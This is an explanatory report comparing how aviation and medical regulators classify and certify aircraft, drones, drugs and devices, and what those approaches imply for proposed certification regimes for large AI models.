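The severity scale sets the requirements for each system on an aircraft, but regulators first have to decide which rulebook applies to the whole aircraft. Until 2017, that decision depended heavily on weight and engine type for small airplanes. Both also affected how often failures were allowed. FAA guidance from 2011 allowed a catastrophic failure once in a million flight hours for a typical single-engine piston airplane weighing less than 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg), a thousand times the rate allowed for an airliner.

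Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations covers small airplanes. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains that weight and engine type once had a "clear relationship" with performance and complexity. Then manufacturers learned to build fast, complex airplanes that weighed no more than simple ones. The FAA responded by adding stricter standards to Part 23, often borrowed from the rules for airliners. Because the categories were still based on weight, some of these standards also applied to simple, slow airplanes that posed less risk and didn't need them. This made the simpler airplanes expensive and slow to certify.

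Under the new rule, which took effect in August 2017, the number of passenger seats determines an airplane's certification level. Level 1 is for airplanes with at most one passenger, level 2 for two to six, level 3 for seven to nine, and level 4 for ten to 19. The FAA also divides airplanes by speed. Low-speed airplanes have a maximum normal operating speed of no more than 250 knots (about 460 km/h) and no more than 0.6 times the speed of sound. The two measures indicate how many people an accident might kill and how demanding the airplane is to design and fly.

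The new rule also replaced many detailed design requirements with broader statements of what an airplane must achieve. Manufacturers can meet these statements by following industry standards, so the technical detail can change faster than the regulation. In May 2025 the FAA (2025) accepted such standards, some with changes, for 65 sections of Part 23. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, warned during the consultation that industry standards had in one case failed to protect against flutter, a vibration that can tear an aircraft apart. The FAA replied that it would still decide whether each standard was good enough.

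NATCA, a union that represents FAA engineers as well as air traffic controllers, wanted to keep a weight criterion because a heavier airplane crashes with more energy. The FAA answered that it would address this danger directly by regulating the equipment on board and how pilots may operate the airplane.

NATCA also warned that manufacturers had previously used seat numbers to get around operating rules. The FAA conceded that some manufacturers might limit seats to qualify for a lower level, and wrote that this possibility is "inherent in any attempt to establish different levels of safety". It relied on commercial incentives to discourage this, since an airplane with fewer seats is less useful and earns less. Removing a seat after certification does not lower the standard the airplane must meet, and moving to a higher level requires recertification.

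Brazil's regulator suggested using stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the airplane up, partly because a manufacturer could declare an artificially low maximum speed. The FAA rejected the idea because some new designs could take off almost vertically and still fly faster than 250 knots, so their low stall speed would have made them look simple.

To be certified under Part 23, an airplane must still weigh 19,000 pounds (about 8,600 kg) or less at take-off and carry no more than 19 passengers. Two manufacturers, Air Tractor and Textron, pointed out that keeping the weight limit contradicted the FAA's own reasoning. Textron proposed limiting the load to 6,000 pounds instead. The FAA replied that changing Part 23's upper limit was beyond the scope of the project and could affect how it certified larger airplanes. It did not argue that risk changed at 19,000 pounds.

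### Light-sport aircraft

The FAA created the light-sport category in 2004 for recreational aircraft weighing no more than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), or 1,430 pounds if they operated from water. Certification was less demanding than under Part 23. The FAA largely relied on manufacturers' declarations that their aircraft met industry standards.

The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023) reports that when the agency assessed 14 manufacturers, most of the facilities could not fully substantiate their statements. The FAA introduced regular audits in response. Even so, light-sport airplanes had a lower rate of fatal accidents than comparable amateur-built ones, though a higher rate than small airplanes certified to the stricter rules. The FAA had intended roughly this result, but it does not prove that self-declaration works well, because the groups may also have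 differed in their pilots and the kinds of flying they did.

The weight limit also discouraged some of the safety precautions the regulator wanted. Stronger airframes, extra fuel and safety equipment all add weight, so a manufacturer near the limit might have to leave them out. The FAA granted eleven exemptions for heavier aircraft, up to 1,850 pounds, after finding that the additional weight would allow significant safety improvements.

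In July 2025 the agency published a final rule, known as MOSAIC, that removed the limit. The FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet* gives the same reason, that weight limits "hinder incorporation of safety-enhancing designs and equipment". The new certification requirements took effect in July 2026. Light-sport airplanes may now have up to four seats and a stall speed of up to 61 knots (113 km/h) in landing configuration. The previous stall speed limit was 45 knots, as Aerospace America reports, but it applied with the flaps retracted. Lowering the flaps reduces the stall speed, so the actual increase is larger than the 16-knot difference between the two limits.

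Stall speed still restricts weight indirectly. At the stall, a wing produces just enough lift to support the aircraft, and lift rises with the square of speed:

maximum weight ∝ wing area × (stall speed)²

MOSAIC also raised the flaps-retracted stall speed limit for airplanes that sport pilots may fly, from 45 to 59 knots. With the same wing, this would permit (59/45)² ≈ 1.7 times as much weight. The FAA (2023) described the weight limit as based on stall speed when it announced the proposal. Designers can now add weight if they fit a larger or more effective wing to keep the landing speed down.

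The FAA had refused to use stall speed in Part 23 nine years earlier. The two decisions are compatible, because stall speed is a good indicator of how fast a conventional light airplane will hit the ground in a forced landing, but a poor indicator of the complexity of a fast aircraft that can take off vertically. Light-sport helicopters have no fixed wings to stall, so they need other limits.

### When mass is a fair proxy for harm

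Weight remains important in the rules for drones, and there the reason is physical. A moving object's kinetic energy is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

At a given speed, a drone with twice the mass strikes with twice the energy. Small drones of similar shape fall at broadly similar speeds, so mass alone is a reasonable guide to how badly a falling drone could injure someone.

US owners of recreational drones have to register any that weigh more than 250 grams. An FAA task force derived that figure in 2015 from an estimate that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has about a 30 per cent chance of killing a person it hits on the head. A 250-gram drone falling at about 25 metres per second has ½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules. The task force then allowed for how rarely drones fail and how seldom a falling one would hit an unprotected person, and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

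Above 250 grams, American and European rules partly replace weight with what it is a proxy for, the energy a drone would transfer to a person it hit. In the United States, a heavier drone can qualify to fly over people if its impact would cause no more injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy, or 25 foot-pounds under tighter operating restrictions. In the EU, a drone can enter the second-lightest class by weighing less than 900 grams or by transferring less than 80 joules to a person's head. A manufacturer can therefore fit a softer body or a parachute instead of making the drone lighter. The standard American small-drone rules and Europe's low-risk category still limit weight to 25 kg (55 pounds).

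Mass predicts danger best for a simple object whose main risk is hitting someone. It predicts much less about an airplane, where the danger also depends on speed, the number of people on board and how the controls behave. For example, MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal 737 MAX crashes, added practically no weight to the airplane.

### Machine learning on board

Machine learning is difficult to certify under DO-178C. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a written requirement, then measure how much of the code their tests have run. Nearly all of a neural network's code runs on every input, so a single test could cover almost all of it without showing how the network would respond to an unusual runway. That response comes from the parameters, which no engineer wrote to meet a particular requirement.

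The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk applications. A manufacturer that wants to put machine learning in an aircraft can use the existing process for unusual features, in which it agrees with the FAA on a means of compliance and the FAA writes special conditions where necessary.

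The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards general rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data.

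EASA sets stricter requirements the more severe a failure could be and the more authority people give the system, regardless of its parameter count. A small network that controls an aircraft can therefore need far more evidence than a large one that helps a mechanic search a manual.

### What carries over to AI models

The order of the process would transfer most easily to AI, since it does not depend on the physics of flight. Before training ends, a certifier and a developer could agree on which dangers to examine, which tests to run and which results count as a pass, with special conditions for capabilities that existing rules do not cover. Aviation's rules on changes would also be useful, because developers often update models after release.

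The lessons about delegation apply to the private certifiers in several American proposals. If the developer chooses what to tell these certifiers, they may approve a system without knowing about its important features. A duty to list every significant change, as in the 2020 law, would make concealment harder but would not help with a danger the developer had failed to notice.

The numerical safety targets are much harder to copy. Testing alone would require about 3 billion hours without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid this by calculating the overall failure rate from the failure rates of independent parts, but a language model has no comparable parts. Its failures may not be random either, because some users will deliberately search for a request that gets past its safeguards, whereas aircraft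 designers rarely have to assume that passengers are trying to cause a failure.

Recalling a dangerous model is only sometimes possible. An airworthiness directive works because the FAA knows which aircraft exist and who owns them. A developer that hosts its own model could obey a similar order within hours, but nobody can reliably find and repair every copy of an open-weight model.

A law could use parameter count as the FAA uses 19,000 pounds, to mark the outer edge of a set of rules while other measures make the finer distinctions. Parameter count is less suited to that role than weight, because no equation links it to harm as mass is linked to the energy of a crash. A parameter limit is also easier to evade. The FAA could tolerate some manipulation of seat numbers because an airplane with fewer seats earns less money, but a developer who distils a 12-billion-parameter model into one with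 9 billion may lose little capability, and the smaller model is cheaper to run.

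## How does medicine decide which products need approval, and how are they approved?

Under American law, a product's intended use determines whether it counts as a drug or a medical device, for example if a company sells it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The harm it could do then largely determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. Medical regulators have never used a weight limit to decide which products need approval. A pacemaker weighing about 25 grams must pass the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) strictest device review, while a hand-cranked hospital bed several thousand times as heavy needs no review before sale.

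The FDA infers intended use mainly from what the manufacturer claims on labels, in advertising and elsewhere. A chatbot sold as a general assistant is normally not a medical device, even if users describe chest pains to it, but the same chatbot sold to detect heart attacks would be.

This trigger also misses products it should cover. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Yet Harvard Business Review ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI in 2025. People evidently use general chatbots for this purpose whether or not the companies advertise it.

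A change in guidance can also alter whether the same program counts as a medical device. In 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions. According to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, a program that predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure and a blood test may no longer count as a device, but a program that analyses medical images still does.

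### Three classes of device, three routes to market

The FDA puts each type of device into one of three classes. Class I devices, such as bandages, pose little risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps and most software that reads scans, pose a moderate risk and usually have to meet extra requirements written for their type. Class III covers devices that keep patients alive, many implants, and others that could cause serious harm. A new type of device also starts in class III unless the FDA moves it to a lower class.

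Manufacturers whose devices need a review use one of three main routes. The fees below, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page, apply to the fiscal year that began in October 2026. They are 10 per cent higher than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee | FDA's review target |
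|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo | A new type of device poses low or moderate risk that ordinary controls can manage | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that a class III device is safe and effective | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel |

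The targets count only the days when the FDA is working on the application, so a manufacturer that has to answer questions waits longer.

In a 510(k) application, the manufacturer picks a device already on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

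The comparison only helps if the predicate was safe. Many early predicates were already on sale in 1976, when Congress passed the main device law, and the FDA had never reviewed them. In 2011, partly for this reason, an Institute of Medicine panel recommended replacing the route. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, also describes predicate creep, in which each device differs a little from the one before until the latest has drifted far from the use the FDA first considered. The same could happen if a certifier judged each AI model by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

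The De Novo route avoids this for the first device of its kind, because the FDA examines the device itself. If the FDA grants the request, later manufacturers can use that device as a predicate. Viz.ai, for example, obtained a De Novo authorisation in 2018 for software that alerts specialists to a possible stroke. AI Health Global's *FDA-cleared AI health tools* points out that an authorisation covers only the stated use. Software authorised to flag one kind of stroke therefore needs a further clearance before the company can sell it for another.

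### Drug trials and the burden of proof

For drugs, the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination approval regulation. They argue that the two parts strengthen each other. The FDA can insist on rigorous trials because it controls access to the market, and companies test more because the FDA sets a higher standard than they would set themselves.

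Congress took more than half a century to build this system. A 1906 law let officials act against adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but only after they were on sale. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period.

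Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 ended automatic approval when the FDA missed its deadline. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA's consent and provide substantial evidence that its drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. The American AI Security Act follows the 1938 approach, since a developer could release a model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline.

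After laboratory and animal studies, a drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, phase 1 typically tests safety and dosage on fewer than 100 people over several months, phase 2 studies efficacy and side effects in up to several hundred patients for up to two years, and phase 3 studies the same things in up to 3,000 people over one to four years. Before a trial begins, the company and the FDA agree on its endpoints, the outcomes they will use to judge the drug, such as survival after a year.

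Even a phase 3 trial can miss rare harms. If none of *n* participants suffers a particular side effect, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

3 ÷ n

With 3,000 participants that is 1 in 1,000, so among a million later patients, up to about 1,000 could suffer a side effect that nobody saw in the trial. This is why the FDA can order further studies after approval, require new warnings or have a drug withdrawn. But Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

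Medicine uses proxies mainly to decide whether to approve a product, rather than to decide which products need approval. For example, the FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. Researchers can check this proxy against later survival figures, but they still disagree about how much to trust it.

### Private certifiers in Europe and the PIP implants

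Public agencies approve drugs in Europe too, but private companies called notified bodies certify most of the riskier medical devices. National authorities designate and supervise these companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one of them. The notified body examines the manufacturer's technical documents and quality control system. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the European Union.

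Fraud by the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed the weakness of this arrangement. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, at least 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

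A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland could have done everything the law normally required and still missed the fraud. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

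There is evidence that competition for customers can make private certifiers lax, although one manufacturer's fraud isn't enough to prove that they are. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant, modelled on a dangerous real one, and found a notified body prepared to approve it. Government certifiers can also be deceived, as the FAA was over the 737 MAX. Still, an FDA inspector who visited PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, found serious faults in its manufacturing.

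The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. It also limits certificates to five years, after which manufacturers must renew them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing that time limit to reduce the burden on manufacturers. American proposals for private AI certifiers would need to give them similar powers to inspect developers unannounced, and to include a way to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

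Europe sorts medical devices by how much harm they could cause into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and notified bodies examine nearly everything above class I. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or in IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, or in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Other medical software is in class I.

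Under the previous law, manufacturers could put much of their software in class I and declare its compliance themselves. Rule 11 requires an outside body to examine most diagnostic software. As with aviation software, the class depends on the consequences of an error, not the size of the program.

### What the FDA's AI authorisations rest on

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76 per cent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives 1,451 for the year before. More than 95 per cent of the authorisations have come through the 510(k) route, and premarket approvals are very rare. The list is based on public information and is incomplete.

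Clearance by similarity often involves little clinical evidence. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, Lin and colleagues reviewed the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not report the study's design, and more than 95 per cent left out patients' demographics. Only six devices had data from randomised trials. The summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA saw, but a hospital choosing software usually has only the public version.

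In the same journal that year, Lee and colleagues reported that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, though this does not show that validation would have prevented them. Large public companies accounted for most of the recalls, possibly because their products are more widely used and more people notice the faults.

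These findings mostly concern the approval standard. The devices needed FDA review because of their intended use, but the 510(k) route let manufacturers rely on comparisons with earlier devices, and those comparisons missed some faults.

### Approving updates in advance

Developers usually want to retrain a model as new data arrive, and applying again for each version would be slow. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they might create. It can then make those changes without applying again.

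Suppose a company sells software that detects lung nodules on images from three brands of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a fourth brand. The company could then release the new version under the plan only if that version found at least 90 per cent of the nodules in an independent set of images and did no worse than before on the original three brands. The company could not use the plan to start selling the software for diagnosing pneumonia, because a major change of intended use needs a new application.

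This kind of plan could suit routine updates to a certified AI model, such as faster processing or improved refusals. It would be less useful for a new generation of a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know which capabilities will appear and so cannot specify the tests in advance.

### Medical devices built on language models

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. Patients speak or write to a language model, but Steptoe reports that a separate algorithm with fixed rules calculates the dose. The company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. The Medical Futurist says no authorised device uses one, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance unless the claim covers only devices in which the language model makes the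 medical decision.

The FDA took 85 days to reach its decision on UpDoc, according to its database. UpDoc is a class II device and, according to a copy of the agency's summary published by the consultancy Innolitics, falls under a regulation written for calculators of normal lung function. That classification makes sense for the fixed algorithm, which calculates a dose. It would fit poorly if the language model chose the dose itself, because no calculator on the market would be a convincing predicate.

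The FDA set out possible approaches to such devices in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes grading risk on two scales, neither of which measures the size of the model. The first is how much the software does, which ranges from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. The second is how badly a wrong output could hurt the patient.

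Testing would borrow from how medicine trains and licenses doctors. The manufacturer would first put the device through standard tests of clinical knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. The FDA considers this necessary because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the manufacturer would set the scoring method and pass mark beforehand. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example by running the software on real cases without letting it affect treatment. Only some devices would need a full clinical trial.

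The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original tests periodically and have clinicians review samples of real use. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that the agency has offered this exchange before but been reluctant to make it in practice.

Many manufacturers will build on another company's language model and know little about how it works. The paper suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information in a master file. Submitting the file would not authorise the model for any use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA is therefore considering certifying finished medical products and has not proposed to certify the general-purpose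 models inside them. If a developer changes its model, the manufacturer may have to test its device again. The FDA has asked for advice on this problem, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

Supporters of an "FDA for AI" would go further and require approval for the general-purpose model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that such models are newer than class III devices, at least as complex, and could do as much harm. It favours approving models before they go on the market, because a fault in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it. Developers would have to supply the evidence, which would give them a reason to explain their technology to the regulator.

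Much of the disagreement is about what the evidence would consist of. A drug is a fixed compound with a stated use, and a trial gives it to people with the relevant disease and measures an agreed endpoint. For devices, the Ada Lovelace Institute gives the hypothetical example of software that guides a robotic arm to a vein. Its developer tests it on 750 patients, 50 at each of 15 sites, and aims for 98 per cent accuracy. A general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and drafts contracts, so no single accuracy figure would show whether it is safe, and 750 people could not represent its users.

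Carpenter and Ezell consider measuring risk one of the two greatest obstacles. Drug regulators, for instance, know that many compounds damage the liver, and they have tests for the damage and decades of data on how often it leads to a transplant or death. Nobody has comparable records for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

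The regulated product is also harder to define. Customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A failed drug usually stays in the laboratory, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve large training runs as well as releases.

They name enforcement as the other major obstacle. A drug company can hardly run a clinical trial in secret, because hospitals and ethics boards take part, and insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. An AI developer, by contrast, can train and test a model on its own computers. The largest training runs are easier to detect because they need so many chips, but that may not help with smaller models or with developers abroad.

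The contrast between drugs and AI models can be overstated, however. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, calls a drug's risks "bounded and measurable" and argues that certifying a language model would give at best a false sense of security. But American doctors routinely prescribe drugs for purposes the FDA has never approved. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that these uses made up about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs. Approval makes a drug's main effects better known, and doctors, who need a licence and can face lawsuits, manage much of the remaining uncertainty. AI differs mainly in having few professions or institutions that can do this.

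Lyons also praises Anthropic for finding dangerous hacking abilities in its Mythos model before release and restricting access to it. That example supports his claim that developers sometimes act responsibly without being forced to, but it also weakens his case against certification, because it shows that testing before release can find at least some serious dangers.

The AI Now Institute (2024) concludes more narrowly that the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, where a regulator can say what the product is for and test whether it does that safely. For underlying models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. FDA-style approval would suit a medical chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. It would do little about a person who uses a general model directly to plan an attack, since that person would not seek approval.

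One reply to these objections is to spread approval over several stages, as drug trials do. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have developers notify the regulator of large training runs and get approval before putting a model on the market, and again for high-risk applications. After release, companies would report incidents and near misses, and would have to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful. A developer could also release a model to a few hundred testers, then selected customers, then the public, with a review at each step. This would help with mistakes that are frequent enough to show up in a small group and mild enough to correct afterwards.

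Staging helps much less with rare disasters. As with drugs, 3,000 trouble-free users would not rule out a serious failure that affects 1 in 1,000 people. The first such failure might also be the disaster the law was meant to prevent.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the obstacles could be overcome gradually. American regulators could at first act only after a drug was on sale, and they gained the power to block drugs before sale only as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could likewise produce the measurements that an approval system needs. Countries with weaker rules might also tighten them. European drug regulation, for example, was once laxer than American regulation, but many observers now consider it stricter. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that a gradual approach could be too slow for the most severe risks.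 Congress strengthened drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, but a sufficiently bad AI disaster might leave less opportunity to learn from it.

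## How would a certification regime for AI models work, step by step?

The fullest published design for certifying AI models is *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal modelled mainly on the FAA's process for aircraft. A company would need approval from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, part of the Department of Energy, before training a very large model and again before using or releasing it.

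### From first idea to certificate

Suppose a company is planning Larch, an imaginary language model with 1 trillion parameters, all active for every token, and 50 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

In the ideation phase, the company talks informally with the agency about Larch's design and which of its expected abilities the company could show to be safe. It then reports how much compute it plans to use. Larch needs a certificate because its planned compute reaches the trigger of 10^26 FLOP. (A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach that level.) The agency may also require a certificate for a model below the threshold if its design or expected abilities are unusual. All other projects leave the process here.

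Before training, the agency appoints a board of its own senior officials and independent machine-learning experts to make the decision at each later gate. The company applies to the board for a training authorisation. Its application describes the model, the training data and the planned uses, and gives a timetable with the number of operations in each stage of training. It also describes the safety measures during training and the security of the data centres, and forecasts what Larch will be able to do at various points in training.

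The board examines the forecast most closely. It predicts how the model will perform in tests of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. Larch's developer might predict that after a third of its training the model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. The forecast determines how much protection the company must have in place when training starts, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than predicted. Companies have a reason to be accurate, because guessing too high means paying for protection they didn't need and guessing too low risks a pause. However, scaling laws predict a model's average error on the next token much better than they predict a particular skill, so the company may have to give wide ranges, which leave the board little to check. If the board doesn't find the company's reasoning convincing, it can refuse to let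 training begin.

During training, inspectors check the security measures and compare each checkpoint with the forecast. If Larch solves 65 per cent of the hacking exercises instead of the forecast 50, the company must revise its later forecasts, and the agency may demand tighter security. The board can halt training if the new forecast would have led it to refuse authorisation. It could also halt training if, a third of the way through, the model already matches the best in the world and is still improving quickly.

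Meanwhile, the two sides prepare for the final examination. The agency leads the drafting of the certification basis, which lists the requirements, and the company leads the planning of experiments to show that Larch meets each one. The requirements depend on the planned use, so a model for the company's own staff would face fewer rules about bias than a public chatbot. The agency can add special conditions as it learns more about the model. For example, if a checkpoint can operate websites by itself, the agency might require Larch to obey the files that site owners use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Training usually lasts several months, so doing this work at the same time shortens the wait afterwards. The phase ends when the agency has accepted both documents and received the finished model.

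In the fourth phase, compliance showing and finding, the company runs the experiments and argues from the results that Larch meets each requirement. It must try to bring out the model's worst behaviour using any method real users would have. The agency has full access to the parameters, repeats a sample of the experiments without telling the company which ones, and can add its own private tests.

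If the board is not satisfied, it can ask for more evidence. If it decides that Larch cannot meet the requirement as it stands, the company can change the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask for a certificate with narrower uses. The company might offer Larch only to customers it has vetted, for example. If the board approves, it issues instructions for keeping the model safe and a deployment card that lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal.

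After deployment, the company reports incidents and near misses, and periodically retests Larch with the agency. Inspectors can visit, and the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The procedure is thorough, but *Certified Safe* does not say what the certification basis should contain. It rates writing a complete list of requirements, and finding experiments that prove that a model meets each one, as "deep" challenges, meaning that the system will not work without much more research. An agency could therefore follow every step and still certify a dangerous model because nobody had thought of the relevant requirement.

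### Who should issue the certificate?

A government agency can forbid a release, force a company to open its premises and use secret intelligence about threats. Its main weakness is staffing, because AI companies pay much more than governments do.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have private bodies compete to certify developers. A government commission would license several of them, and each would write its own standards and audit its clients once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers could choose their certifying body. In return for joining, if a customer misused a certified developer's model and injured someone, the victim could not sue the developer for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this to the telephone network, where the victims of a fraud committed by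 phone cannot sue the phone company. He hopes that competition will hold down costs and encourage new methods, such as using AI to write tests and monitor compliance.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

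That threat should work fairly well against carelessness that soon causes visible harm. It would do less about rare disasters, because a certifier that ignored them could look as good as a strict one for years while charging less. The threat would also be harder to carry out if certification were mandatory, because a disgraced certifier's clients would have no valid certificate, and the government might hesitate to take several popular models off the market at once. Under Ball's scheme, those clients could keep selling their models and would merely face ordinary lawsuits. A mandatory version would need a grace period, or a public certifier that could take over the clients.

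Some American industries pay for their own standards bodies, which work under government supervision. FINRA oversees stockbrokers, NERC sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accountants who audit listed companies. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar non-profit body for AI. Private auditors would examine AI companies, and the body would supervise the auditors. It could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit to see whether the results agree, and withdraw accreditation from auditors that do poor work.

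Such a body could pay higher salaries than a government and revise technical standards faster, while the government kept the final say over them. But the industry could come to control it, so Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside AI and auditing a significant share of its board seats and fund it from several sources.

A law could also have accredited firms test the model and an agency decide whether the developer may release it. The FAA similarly delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification, but to Boeing's own employees.

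### The model, the product or the company

*Certified Safe* proposes certifying the model rather than individual products. If a model can help someone attack a computer network, every product built on it potentially can too, and examining the model once is more efficient than examining thousands of products.

Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, proposes certifying the finished product instead. A product's instructions, extra data and fine-tuning all affect what the user sees, so he compares checking only the model to an FDA that evaluates a drug's ingredients but never the drug. To certify a mental health coach, experts would write realistic questions, good answers and a scoring guide. The certifier would publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest secret so that developers could not train on them. Experts would mark the first products by hand, and software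 could take over much of the marking later. One product could hold several certificates, for instance as a mental health coach and as a dietary coach.

A patient would learn much more from this than from a certificate for the underlying model. But like FDA approval of medical chatbots, it would not address direct misuse of a general model, which is the main concern of most proposals for certifying large models.

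Ball prefers to regulate the company. Developers adjust their models' parameters almost weekly, he writes, so a rule that applies to "the model" applies to something that keeps changing. Oversight of the company would cover its research and business practices as well as all its models, including those that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model may pass every test and still cause harm if managers ignore their own release rules or someone steals its parameters. They call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about the whole from examining one part.

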